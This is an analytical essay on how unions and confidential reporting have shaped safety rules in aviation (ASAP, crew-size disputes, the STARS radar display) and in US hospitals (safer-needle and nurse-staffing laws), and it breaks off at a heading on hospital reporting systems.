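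The auditors also warned that people saw ASAP as an amnesty, but their survey evidence was thin. When the FAA asked committees whether outsiders regarded the process as a "get out of jail free" giveaway, 5 of 10 said yes in 2005, 2 of 12 in 2006 and 1 of 4 in 2007. The auditors' criticism of the rules' wording was stronger. Committees had to exclude any "intentional disregard for safety", but the FAA had given only two examples and no definition. The 2020 rules define reckless and intentional conduct separately.

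Other criticisms concerned what happened after a committee accepted a report. One airline's employees filed 310 reports in a quarter, and the FAA's summary listed three safety improvements but did not describe the other reports. The same problems, such as missed checklist items, came up quarter after quarter. The inspector general took this as a sign of failure, although it could also mean that pilots kept reporting a hazard that no airline can eliminate. Stronger evidence is that 4 of 10 committees in 2005, and 4 of 12 in 2006, said their airline had not carried out some of their recommendations. The FAA fully accepted seven of the inspector general's eight recommendations, including one for a central database to look for national trends, and partly accepted the other.

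Secrecy is the harder objection. Airlines guarded the reports so closely that even the auditors could not read them, and in 2007 the inspector general had found that a committee's acceptance of a report led to the loss of useful information about a near-collision risk on a runway at Chicago O'Hare. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003), an order that exempts ASAP material from freedom of information requests, argues that airlines kept reports on their premises for fear of disclosure, so without a promise of secrecy the FAA would receive nothing it could publish or act on. The order lets the agency release summaries that name no airline or employee.

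The promise of confidentiality did not bind the courts. In 2006, a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. A federal judge later upheld an order to release the airline's ASAP reports because Congress had never passed a law to keep them confidential.

Some of the material reaches the public through NASA. More than 62 per cent of the reports NASA received from airline employees around 2010 had started as ASAP reports, but NASA does not receive the committee's investigation. In 2003 the FAA also rejected a request to keep the agreements themselves secret, saying that the public has a right to know when the agency relaxes enforcement. A passenger can read the agreements and some of the pilots' accounts, but cannot find out which of a committee's recommendations an airline turned down.

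## Pilots and controllers in disputes over cockpit crews and radar software

When a pilot reports a misleading chart, other people decide whether to correct it. Pilots' and controllers' unions also try to influence such decisions. In 1981 the pilots' union ALPA lost an argument that new jets needed a third crew member. In 1997 air traffic controllers forced the redesign of radar software whose menus could hide aircraft.

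ALPA, founded in 1931, lobbied for the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which created an Air Safety Board to investigate accidents independently of the officials who regulated the airlines. The Act reserved one of the board's three seats for an airline pilot. President Roosevelt abolished the board in 1940 despite ALPA's protests.

Today ALPA can take part in NTSB accident investigations as a "party", a status the NTSB offers to organisations whose employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and that can supply technical experts. The union's experts can examine wreckage, join the groups that interview crews and study flight data, and propose findings at the end. They work under the NTSB's investigators and may not release information without permission. The union cannot send lawyers, and it has no part in the NTSB's analysis or its decision on probable cause. The airline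 and the manufacturer usually have the same status, so each party can challenge the others' account of the facts.

### The dispute over a third crew member

Large jets of the 1970s carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Airlines had flown smaller jets with two pilots since the mid-1960s, and in August 1980 the FAA approved the new McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 for a crew of two. The pilots' union, ALPA, objected. An agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981 and led to a presidential task force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. President Reagan appointed its three members three days later and gave them 120 days to report.

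*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) acknowledges that most supporters of a third crew member did not call two-pilot aircraft unsafe. They argued that a third person gave the crew spare capacity when unexpected work piled up. This person could look out for other aircraft, handle calls from the airline and the cabin, and help if a pilot collapsed. They also said that automation was less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often added to the work. ALPA criticised the FAA's tests for relying on test pilots instead of ordinary airline pilots and for not measuring mental workload.

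Manufacturers, airlines and many pilots replied that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the other two. They also argued that if calls from the cabin were a problem, airlines should stop them.

The task force examined 230 accidents involving American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. In 74 of them, investigators had named a crew member as a cause or factor.

| | Two-member crews | Three-member crews |
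|---|---|---|
| **All accidents per million departures** | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| **Crew-related accidents per million departures** | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| **All accidents per million hours** | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| **Crew-related accidents per million hours** | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. Two-member crews had 16 per cent fewer crew-related accidents per departure but 65 per cent more per hour, because their flights were shorter. Judging by the table, their flights averaged about 55 minutes, against 1 hour 50 minutes for three-member crews. McLucas and colleagues thought the rate per departure more meaningful because most accidents happen near airports.

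Boeing and ALPA had each produced statistics that supported their position. Boeing claimed a better record for two-member crews, but the task force could not see that crew size had mattered in most of the accidents. ALPA complained that Boeing had put wide-body jets, which had more accidents, in the three-member group, but then put turboprops, which had a higher rate of crew-related accidents than jets, in its own two-member group. The FAA had also found an advantage for two-member crews, but it disappeared when the task force removed 50 accidents that the FAA should have excluded under its own criteria.

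ALPA's best evidence came from pilots' confidential reports to NASA. Two-member crews seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-member crews, although the task force had to guess the crew size in many of the reports. When three-member crews reported near-collisions that they had seen in time to avoid, the third person had spotted the other aircraft first in 37 per cent of cases. That is close to the one-third share expected if all three were equally watchful, and it does not show how often the two pilots would have missed the other aircraft altogether.

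In July 1981 the task force unanimously concluded that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80, and potentially the coming Boeing 757 and 767 and Airbus A310, and that safety did not justify adding a third. It judged two-member crews "at least as safe" as three-member crews because it had found no clear difference. That inference is questionable because 74 accidents are too few to rule out a modest difference, but a large one would probably have been visible over the more than 19 million departures that two-member crews had made by then.

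ALPA did better on other matters. The task force recommended adding airline pilots to the FAA's certification teams, installing collision-avoidance systems quickly and shielding crews from distractions. It also wanted the FAA to consider stronger immunity for pilots who report to NASA.

Two pilots became the normal crew for new airliners, and flying kept getting safer. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, American passenger airlines went almost sixteen years without another on that scale. This record counts against ALPA's claim that the skies were too "hostile" for a crew of two. It does not prove that a third crew member would have been useless, because equipment and training also improved, partly in ways ALPA had asked for. ALPA now credits current standards, including the two-pilot crew, with making aviation the safest form of transport.

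### The proposal to leave one pilot at the controls

The union now defends two-pilot crews. Travel Tomorrow reported that Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval of "extended minimum-crew operations". One pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept outside the cockpit, and both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. A possible later stage would have a single pilot for the whole flight.

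The manufacturers gave two main reasons for letting one pilot fly alone during cruise, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. There were too few pilots, and a pilot would sleep better in a proper rest area than in a cockpit seat. Airlines could also send two pilots on some long flights that now need three or four. Pilots flying alone would have to meet higher standards of health and experience.

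In March 2023 ALPA, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations launched the "Safety Starts with 2" campaign. They called the plan to reduce cockpit crews a profit-driven scheme and cited a 2017 study by NASA and the FAA that found unacceptable risks in single-pilot flight, especially in emergencies. Flight Safety Foundation reports, however, that the ultimate goal of NASA's research included automation that might one day allow smaller crews.

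EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether the cruise proposal could be as safe as current practice. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) is based on interviews, a large survey and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. In the experiments, the second pilot was away for 150 minutes at a time, including the time needed to wake up and be ready to work.

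People think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking, a state known as sleep inertia. The experimental procedure therefore barred the woken pilot from touching the controls or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, but the researchers found that most participants had trouble following this rule in the tests of equipment failures. Several thought it unrealistic, particularly when the captain had been asleep. No one could check the solo pilot's decisions either. One pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and it went uncorrected until the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

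A solo pilot might also fall ill. An earlier simulator study suggested that another pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice, and Rutten and colleagues judged that existing sensors could not detect illness as well as another pilot, particularly when the signs were subtle. A solo pilot could not leave the seat to use the toilet, which healthy pilots do about every two hours.

In a more favourable result, crews who had cut short a solo period handled an engine fire as well as crews who had not, but the second pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

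Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". That is weaker than a finding that the plan is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to help the solo pilot, so they could not judge how well those systems would work.

In 1981, the task force accepted two-pilot jets because nobody had shown that they were less safe. EASA reversed the burden of proof for solo cruising, requiring evidence that it was as safe before accepting it. The difference is reasonable because airlines had flown two-pilot jets for more than fourteen years before the task force reported, but they have no comparable record of long solo periods with the other pilot asleep.

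EASA now wants manufacturers to develop "smart cockpit" equipment and prove its value with two pilots on duty before it considers smaller crews. According to ALPA, its president, Jason Ambrosi, attributed the regulator's change of course to "extraordinary pressure" from pilots. The pressure was real, but EASA gave technical reasons for the change and said that the study's result matched its expectations. In January 2025, five months before the study's final report, EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). The campaign may have made EASA more cautious, but nothing EASA has published shows whether it did.

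The dispute is still open. None of the twelve new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) concerns smaller crews, but discussions continue at the UN's civil aviation agency. In the United States, the FAA has recently moved towards larger crews for some business jets. It ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, according to Comoglio's *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (2026).

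On 6 December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) announced it was joining the pilots' campaign. The ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* calls this the first time workers from across aviation have united on the issue.

### Telling a safety argument from a job argument

Pilots' unions have an obvious interest in how many pilots an aircraft needs. Their new allies openly raise concerns about jobs as well as safety. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* warns of "automation-driven de-staffing" that will spread from the cockpit to "the cabin, the ramp, the tower". An outsider cannot easily tell which concern matters more, as was also the case with ALPA's campaign against Norwegian Air International.

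McLucas and colleagues thought it equally wrong to attribute ALPA's position to job security alone and the manufacturers' to profit alone. They reasoned that pilots would not want to burden their airlines with needless costs, because a bankrupt airline employs nobody. This is too generous, since a union can gain jobs from a rule that costs an airline a lot without bankrupting it. Their interviews were more revealing, because pilots used to three-member crews doubted that two-member crews were as safe, while pilots used to two saw no problem. The separate union at American Airlines, whose members also had jobs at stake, took a position between the two sides. Many pilots on either side may have sincerely believed in the arrangement they knew.

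In 1981 ALPA conceded that a third crew member might become unnecessary if conditions improved. The present campaign demands at least two pilots on every flight, at every stage, and Ambrosi has said that no business case justifies fewer. He may be right about today's aircraft, but an unconditional demand would be the same whatever the next simulator study found, so an outsider can learn little about the evidence from it.

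The evidence should also fit the proposal. *Closing Remarks before the Airline Pilots Association International Air Safety Forum*, a September 2024 speech by NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy, describes a near-collision at Austin, Texas. In freezing fog before dawn on 4 February 2023, a controller cleared a FedEx cargo jet to land and a Southwest airliner to take off on the same runway. The FedEx first officer kept glancing outside, although the approach did not require it. At 150 feet he saw the other aircraft's wing and called for the captain to abandon the landing. The aircraft came within 160 feet of each other, with 131 people aboard.

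The Austin incident is a strong argument against having one pilot for a whole flight. It has little bearing on the cruise proposal, under which both pilots would have been in their seats for the landing.

Pilot fatigue supports arguments on both sides of the dispute over cockpit crews. In a European Cockpit Association survey of some 7,200 pilots, nearly 77 per cent reported "microsleeps" in the cockpit during the previous four weeks (Walsh 2026, *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*). A pilot who may nod off should not be alone, but the manufacturers could reply that the same pilot needs a proper bed. A pilots' association ran the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer.

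Support for a union's safety claim counts for more when it comes from people with no jobs at stake. After the Buffalo crash, Congress told the FAA to write stronger rules on pilots' hours and rest. The FAA's proposal covered cargo pilots, but its final rule in 2012 left them out, and Homendy says she keeps hearing that cost was the reason. ALPA has opposed the exclusion for years. Shorter hours would probably mean more jobs for ALPA's members. The NTSB gains nothing from that and has also opposed the exclusion, but neither has persuaded the FAA.

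Some unions have obtained better rest terms in their contracts. Homendy welcomed these but objected to leaving safety to bargaining, because a union may then have to choose between safety and pay, and pilots without a contract don't get the better terms.

### The controllers' strike of 1981

The controllers' union PATCO went on strike in the same year that ALPA's threatened walkout led to a task force. About 13,000 controllers walked out on 3 August 1981 for higher pay, a shorter working week and better retirement terms. PATCO defended the shorter week partly as relief from stress, so its demands also mixed safety with self-interest. The strike was illegal because controllers were federal employees. Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and dismissed more than 11,000 who stayed out. That October the federal labour authority took away PATCO's right to represent controllers.

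The FAA rushed to train replacements. Johnson's *The 1981 Sooners* describes Jack Baldwin, a National Guard helicopter pilot who had spent two years on the waiting list for controller training. He was one of 144 applicants the FAA told to report to its academy immediately.

ALPA's members worked for private airlines and could lawfully strike after the required mediation, so the government had reason to make a deal. PATCO had no legal right to strike, and the controllers it represented lost their jobs and their union. Controllers did not have a national union again until 1987, when NATCA, their current union, won recognition.

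### Controllers and the STARS radar display

NATCA had more success with a narrower complaint about the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS), which was to give controllers new displays of the aircraft within about 50 miles of an airport. The FAA awarded Raytheon the contract in September 1996. It planned to spend $940 million on equipment for 172 radar facilities and to open the first, in Boston, in December 1998.

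A year after the contract, working controllers said the new design would slow them down. Tim Helsing, a controller at Baltimore/Washington airport, complained in Nextgov's *Controllers* (1997) that STARS required more steps for the same work and that he spent less time looking down with the old keyboard. A formal assessment that autumn found 98 usability problems, according to Nextgov's *New air traffic control system highlights need to consider human factors* (2001).

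The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (1997) describes the system's main problems. Information appeared in opaque windows, like those on an office computer, which hid any aircraft behind them. Controllers could change the old display's brightness by turning a knob while watching the traffic, but STARS required four keystrokes and a trackball. The old display drew a tail behind each aircraft to show where it had been, but STARS showed only widely spaced dots. The main and backup systems also signalled the same fault to maintenance technicians in different ways.

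A NATCA member led the group that developed the requirements, and controllers took part in choosing Raytheon. But after the FAA signed the contract, their role was only advisory, and the FAA did not bring in controllers from a range of facilities to try the system until the autumn of 1997. The contract, for instance, required room on the desk for two sizes of writing pad. Raytheon's desk had the room only if the controller pushed the keyboard and trackball to where they were awkward to use. A person checking the desk against the contract might miss this problem, which someone handling traffic would have noticed within minutes.

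The FAA made this worse by squeezing an estimated 32 months of software development and testing into 25. It admitted in its plan of February 1995 that there was no time for "any human factors design development". It also bought a system that Raytheon had developed for controllers in other countries, where traffic was different. Only five months before that plan, after an earlier modernisation programme had failed, the research organisation Mitre had advised the FAA to make better use of prototypes and controller teams.

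The controllers' complaints reached a House subcommittee on 30 October 1997. The inspector general recommended a full evaluation and a formal way of settling the problems, and the FAA agreed. Subcommittee chairman Frank Wolf encouraged the agency to bring in Mitre as a go-between and asked for a report by mid-December. In March 1998, FAA administrator Jane Garvey told Congress that the agency had learned the importance of involving controllers, according to Nextgov's *FAA works with controllers to solve unsafe STARS design* (1998).

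Of the repairs, transparent windows alone would cost an estimated $1 million and take two months of programming. Nextgov's *FAA delays STARS rollout* (1998) reported that in May 1998 the FAA postponed STARS by nine months and promised not to install it until the agency had dealt with the problems. The technicians' union said that its own members' complaints had made little progress. Ten months later, the inspector general told Congress that the human-factors work and other new requirements were still affecting the schedule, according to Nextgov's *Two key FAA programs still plagued by problems, IG says* (1999).

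The controllers' demands were only one cause of delay. Raytheon had already missed a software deadline on 1 September 1997, before the formal assessment, because it was slow to hire programmers, they worked more slowly than planned, and the amount of software had grown. The FAA then expected a further delay of four to five months. GAO's *FAA's STARS Software* noted in January 1998 that the FAA had also dropped one of its planned tests to save time. An earlier trial with working controllers would have taken time too, but Raytheon could have made the changes before writing most of the code.

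Aviation Today's *Putting STARS to Use* (2000) concluded that only working controllers can judge whether engineers have got a radar display right. That goes a little too far, because controllers disagree about which faults matter, and some of their objections, such as those to an unfamiliar keyboard, may fade with practice. Mitre had advised the FAA to collect objective data as a check on the opinions of both controllers and experts. But much of the case against STARS was easy to check, because anyone could see a window cover an aircraft on the screen. The complaint also didn't depend on how many controllers the FAA employed, so outsiders had less reason to suspect that it was really about jobs.

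The FAA already had a better model in another programme, to replace a different set of controllers' displays. In 1996 it had signed two agreements with NATCA for that programme. One gave controllers a national representative and a contact in each region for testing and deployment. The other required a scientific evaluation of how controllers used the equipment, and a working group that included the regional controllers resolved the problems it found. This evaluation also found numerous faults, but the FAA and the union had already agreed how to deal with them.

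## Nurses and the laws on safer needles and staffing levels

American nurses' unions helped win two safety laws. A 1999 California law led to limits on how many patients a hospital can give one nurse, and a 2000 federal law requires employers to use safer needles. The needle law protects nurses from infection and hardly affects how many of them hospitals employ. The staffing law mainly protects patients, but it also creates jobs for nurses, as a third crew member would have done for pilots.

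### The campaign for safer needles

Nurses who draw blood can prick themselves with the used needle and catch a disease from the patient. *Impact of Needlestick Safety & Prevention Act (HR5178) on Hospital Worker Injury* (Phillips, 2012) puts the risk of infection from a contaminated needle or blade at about 0.3 per cent for HIV, 0.5 per cent for hepatitis C and 6 to 30 per cent for hepatitis B. Workers in American hospitals suffered about 385,000 such injuries a year in the late 1990s.

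The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) represented staff at San Francisco General Hospital, which was at the centre of the early AIDS epidemic. In the interview *Needlestick injuries* (2000), an SEIU policy official recalls that a group of unions petitioned OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, in the mid-1980s for a standard on bloodborne diseases. OSHA's staff wrote one, but its political leaders held it back. When Senator Jesse Helms later proposed compulsory HIV tests for all healthcare workers, the unions and Senator Edward Kennedy offered the finished standard as an alternative. By the official's account, only one senator voted against it. OSHA issued the standard in December 1991.

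The standard did not clearly require safer needles, such as those that retract or slide into a sheath after use. *Clinton Signs Bill for Safer Needles* (Holding and Carlsen, 2000) reports that manufacturers had sold them since at least 1988, but hospitals bought few because they cost more. Several federal agencies had some authority over needles, but none wanted to take the lead.

After 1996, SEIU turned to the state legislatures. Lorraine Thiebaud, a nurse at San Francisco General who had seen colleagues infected by needles, lobbied for a California law (*Needlestick prevention legislation is spreading rapidly nationwide*). A series in the San Francisco Chronicle publicised the campaign, and the state passed the law in 1998.

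California's hospitals opposed the first version of the bill, which would have made each of them find the most effective device for every use. Their association estimated that proper testing would take three to five years and about $1 million for each type of device. The hospitals had a good point, since a single hospital could hardly have run those tests. Legislators changed the bill to let hospitals evaluate a few suitable devices, and the association then asked the governor to sign it. Relias Media's *Landmark law enforces use of safer needles* calls this the first time the healthcare industry had supported such a law.

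Price remained a problem. Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital chain, looked at a safety syringe that cost 38 cents when the ordinary one cost 5 cents. It bought about 3.5 million syringes of that size a year, so switching would have added nearly $1.2 million to its annual costs.

Sixteen more states had passed needle laws by November 2000. The SEIU official thought this helped in Washington, because manufacturers facing different rules in each state would prefer a single federal law. Congress passed the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act in October 2000 with support from both parties. The Act set the wording of OSHA's new rule and exempted the agency from the usual rulemaking procedure, so the rule took effect in April 2001, less than six months after President Clinton signed the Act.

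The campaign benefited the union as well as its members' health. The official called needles "a very attractive issue" that members understood at once, and SEIU asked candidates for their position on needles before it would consider supporting them. In Olson's theory, lobbying is a by-product of the services that attract members, but here the lobbying itself helped the union keep its members' interest.

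### The injury log and the duty to ask staff

Much of the Act repeated what OSHA's inspectors had already required under a November 1999 directive, but two provisions drew on what nurses and other staff knew.

Congress's *Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act* (2000) requires employers to keep a log of injuries from contaminated needles and blades. Each entry must give the type and brand of the device, the department, and an explanation of how the injury happened, and the employer must keep the injured worker's identity confidential. The brand is the most useful detail because it can show that one product is causing more injuries than another. NASA's aviation database at first lacked the equivalent detail, the make and model of aircraft. But the Act does not require employers to send their logs to anyone, so a hospital may not learn that the same device is injuring staff elsewhere.

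The other provision requires employers, when they identify, evaluate and select protective devices, to seek the views of non-managerial staff who treat patients and could be injured. Kaiser's experience with one safety syringe suggests why this matters. Kaiser used it for nearly three years, and injuries from syringes of that kind doubled. The nurse had to slide a sheath over the needle by hand after each injection, and more than half the time users of such devices threw them away unsheathed. A nurse with a struggling patient would soon have found that the sheath needed a spare hand, which a purchasing manager might not have noticed.

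Staff may also object to a better device simply because it is new. Some employers told OSHA that staff had resisted devices that required a new technique, and that involving staff in the choice of device helped overcome this resistance.

The duty is easy to satisfy because an employer must ask for staff's views and document having done so, but the Act does not oblige it to follow them. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Bloodborne Pathogens; Needlestick and Other Sharps Injuries; Final Rule* (2001) leaves the method to the employer. A dental office with two hygienists can talk to them from time to time. A large hospital need not ask everyone, provided that the people it asks represent the range of risks. The Act's text mentions only employees, and OSHA allows but does not require an employer to consult staff through their union, although a statement in the U.S. Senate's debate on the *Needlestick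 Safety and Prevention Act* (2000) described the bill as giving employees' representatives a part in the decision too.

Labour unions still regarded the provision as a major victory, because they believed many hospitals were buying the cheapest and least effective safety devices without consulting anyone who used them. The American Hospital Association welcomed it too, perhaps partly because it left the final choice with hospitals. San Francisco's public health network went much further than the Act requires. Its joint labour-management committee set the criteria for safer devices, oversaw trials by the people who would use them, and selected the products to buy.

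### Injuries before and after the needle law

Phillips, Conaway and Jagger (2012), in *Percutaneous Injuries before and after the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act*, examined 23,908 injuries that workers at 85 hospitals in ten states reported between 1995 and 2005. The injury rate had been rising slowly before the Act. In 2001 it dropped by about 38 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 35 to 41 per cent), and it stayed well below its earlier level. The average rate was 4.00 injuries a year per 100 full-time staff before the Act and 2.48 afterwards.

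The study has no comparison group of hospitals not covered by the Act. Hospitals volunteered their data, and some joined or left during the period, although adjusting for region, type of hospital and population density barely changed the result. Hospitals were also under pressure to adopt safer needles from OSHA's 1999 directive, its growing number of citations and the state laws. The federal rule applied for only about the last eight months of 2001, so the sharp fall that year probably reflects all these pressures, not just the Act.

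The database also omits unreported injuries. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Two Decades Later, Are We Safer?* describes a survey of surgeons in training in which 51 per cent had not reported their most recent needle injury. Under-reporting would explain the fall only if it had suddenly become worse in 2001, which seems unlikely because the Act required employers to keep more detailed records.

Two comparisons strengthen the case for the law. Splashes of blood, which safer needles cannot prevent, did not fall nearly as much as needle injuries. Injuries also fell mainly where people had changed their equipment. *Increase in Sharps Injuries in Surgical Settings Versus Nonsurgical Settings*, by Jagger, Berguer and colleagues, covered 87 hospitals from 1993 to 2006. It found that injuries rose from 6.3 to 6.8 per 100 hospital beds in operating rooms, where surgeons were slow to adopt blunt needles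 for stitching, but fell from 24.1 to 16.5 elsewhere.

None of this isolates the effect of asking staff. Nurses' share of all injuries declined after the Act, and Phillips suggests their part in choosing devices may have helped. She also offers other explanations, such as that the new devices suited nurses' work better than other people's.

The improvement later levelled off in Massachusetts, where the Department of Public Health (2025) collects reports from every hospital it licenses. The injury rate fell by about 2.5 per cent a year from 2002 to 2009 and has been roughly flat since. About half of the injuries in 2022 involved devices with safety features. That would be expected once most needles have them, but more than a tenth of injuries happened while someone was activating the feature. The department still urges hospitals to include frontline workers when they choose devices.

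Injury rates in the national database that Phillips used look worse. According to *Needlestick injuries increasing but not always taken seriously*, the rate fell from about 35 injuries per 100 beds in the late 1990s to 22 in 2010–2014, then rose to 31 in 2015–2019. The International Safety Center's *EPINet Report for Needlestick and Sharp Object Injuries* (2025) gives a 2024 rate of 36 per 100 occupied beds. Only 39 hospitals contributed that year, so a change in which hospitals take part could account for much of the rise. The Massachusetts figures are a better guide. The centre, which medical device makers had funded through grants, ran out of money. In July 2025 its director, Mitchell, announced in *2024 EPINet Needlesticks, Sharps, Mucocutaneous Incident Data* (2025) that it would close at the end of the year and that an association of occupational health clinics would take over the data.

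### How California chose its staffing limits

In the 1990s insurers pressed hospitals to cut costs, and some hospitals replaced registered nurses with unlicensed assistants. *Minimum Nurse Staffing Ratios in California Acute Care Hospitals* (Spetz, Seago and colleagues, 2000) describes how Kaiser tried and failed to reduce registered nurses from more than 70 per cent of its nursing staff to 30 per cent. California already required hospitals to calculate each shift's staffing from how ill the patients were, but nurses' unions complained that hospitals designed these calculations to fit their budgets.

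The California Nurses Association (CNA), the state's most prominent nurses' union, wanted fixed limits instead. It sponsored a bill in 1997–98 that Governor Pete Wilson vetoed, and another that his successor, Gray Davis, signed in 1999. The final version required the state health department to set the limits, and the unions and hospitals then argued over them. This table shows the maximum number of patients per nurse under each proposal in five kinds of hospital unit.

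| | CNA's original bill | SEIU | Hospitals' association |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intensive care** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Labour and delivery** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Step-down, for patients leaving intensive care** | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Telemetry, for heart monitoring** | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| **Medical-surgical, for most other adults** | 6 | 4 | 10 |

All three proposals agreed on intensive care, where the state had required one nurse for every two patients for about twenty years. But a medical-surgical ward with 30 patients would have needed three nurses on each shift under the hospitals' proposal, five under the original bill and eight under SEIU's proposal.

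The proposals closely followed their sponsors' interests. Spetz and colleagues found in a survey that almost no hospitals would have had to hire anyone for medical-surgical wards under the hospitals' proposal, although state data put the share at 17 per cent. More than 80 per cent would have had to hire under SEIU's. The unions also differed over whom hospitals should hire. CNA represented registered nurses, and its original bill counted only them. SEIU also represented vocational nurses, who have less training, as well as clerks and other hospital workers. Its plan let vocational nurses count towards most of the limits and set separate minimums for other staff.

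Spetz and colleagues found some evidence that patients did better with more nurses, but none that identified the right number. Hospitals with a reputation for high quality did not consistently have more nurses than others. The state eventually chose a limit of five patients per nurse for medical-surgical wards. The original bill had a limit of six, while SEIU had proposed four and the hospitals ten.

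Many nurse executives opposed the limits, and at a hearing in 2002 the head of a hospital association's nurse leadership council said they were so rigid that they would "cripple" hospitals, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Californians weigh in on nurse staffing plan* (2002). Hospitals sued in December 2003 to overturn key parts of the law, according to Medical News Today, but the limits took effect on 1 January 2004.

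### Whether the limits helped patients

The staffing law clearly changed staffing, but its effect on patients is harder to establish because hospitals with more nurses differ from other hospitals in many other ways. They may have better equipment, which would make nurses look more effective than they are, and they may take sicker patients, which would make nurses look less effective.

The best-known favourable study is *Implications of the California nurse staffing mandate for other states* (2010), by Linda Aiken and colleagues. They surveyed 22,336 hospital nurses in California, Pennsylvania and New Jersey in 2006 and compared workloads with patients' deaths. HealthLeaders Media reports their main estimate that California's limits would have reduced deaths among general surgery patients by 10.6 per cent in Pennsylvania and 13.9 per cent in New Jersey, or 468 deaths in all. This is a projection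 from differences between hospitals at one time. They did not measure how death rates in California changed when the limits took effect.

*The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) compares California's medical-surgical wards before and after the law, in 2000–2002 and 2005–2006. Nurses in 53 hospitals had averaged more than six patients each before the law, and that number fell sharply. Nurses in another 51 hospitals had averaged four or fewer, and that changed little. If the law saved lives, patients should have benefited most in the hospitals that had to add nurses.

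Cook and colleagues found no improvement in patient safety that they could attribute to the staffing law. They measured how often patients died after developing a complication such as pneumonia or sepsis, which alert nurses might catch in time. This rate fell in hospitals of every kind, including those that already met the law's limit. They also found no benefit for bedsores. One possible reason is that hospitals cut other staff and gave their work to nurses, as the unions had feared, but the study could not test this.

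Another before-and-after study, *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation*, used hospitals in other states for comparison and had mixed results. Deaths after complications fell more in some California hospitals than elsewhere, but infections caused by medical care rose more in some. There was no significant change in respiratory failure or in sepsis after surgery. More nurses might notice more infections, so the increase does not necessarily mean that care got worse.

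The strongest evidence for legal limits comes from Queensland, Australia, which introduced them in some public hospitals in 2016. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others, before the change and two years after it. ONS Voice, a nursing publication, reports death rates 18 per cent lower and readmissions 6 per cent lower in the hospitals with limits, while patients' stays became shorter in both groups. The comparison over time makes this more convincing than the 2010 projection. But Queensland did not assign hospitals at random, and its health department recruited the researchers to assess its own policy, according to Queensland Health's *Nurse-to-patient ratios*. Aiken helped lead both this study and the 2010 one, so a similar result from an unconnected team would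 make the evidence much stronger.

More recent research has mostly examined staffing levels without testing a law. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* covers 183,085 patients in eight public hospitals in Catalonia. Patients who received more than 90 per cent of the nursing hours their condition required had a 59 per cent lower risk of dying than those who received less. Other differences between the patients or their wards probably explain part of an effect that large. Having too few nurses plausibly kills people, but the evidence is still divided on whether a fixed legal limit prevents those deaths.

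### Why the needle law met less resistance

Governor Wilson signed California's needle law in 1998 but vetoed CNA's staffing bill from the same legislative session. Cost is one likely reason. Safer syringes cost a few dozen cents more each, while Spetz and colleagues estimated that the staffing proposals would raise hospitals' spending on registered nurses by 4.6 to 30.7 per cent.

The nurses' own exposure also made the needle campaign easier to believe. A nurse infected with HIV at work was plainly a victim, and the SEIU official observed that no politician would openly refuse to protect her. In the staffing dispute, nurses spoke mainly for patients, although overwork can harm nurses too. Their unions also had more to gain from staffing rules. The 1999 law barred unlicensed staff from doing registered nurses' procedures, and National Nurses United, a national union linked to CNA, credits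 it in its own magazine with making hospitals hire back thousands of registered nurses.

The unions could be right despite that interest, as could the hospitals despite their interest in a limit of ten, but outsiders need other evidence to judge. The needle campaign had much more of this evidence than the staffing campaign. Anyone could count injuries and see which device had caused them, but nobody could say why five patients per nurse was safe and six was not.

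In November 2018 Massachusetts voters rejected by a wide margin a ballot measure, backed by the state's main nurses' union, that would have limited the number of patients per nurse. Public affection for nurses, which the SEIU official had said made them ideal campaigners, was not enough to pass it. California's 1999 law has lasted, and in June 2025 the California Nurses Association (2025) urged the state to issue emergency rules extending its limits to psychiatric hospitals, arguing that the law had required limits there all along.

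## Confidential reporting in hospitals

Hospitals began to copy aviation's reporting systems in earnest after *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine. It estimated that medical errors killed as many as 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and argued that hospitals could address only the problems their staff identified and described. American and English health services have since collected millions of reports. But when federal inspectors checked reports against patients' records, they found that staff in American hospitals had reported only about one in seven harmful events.

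### NASA's system for veterans' hospitals

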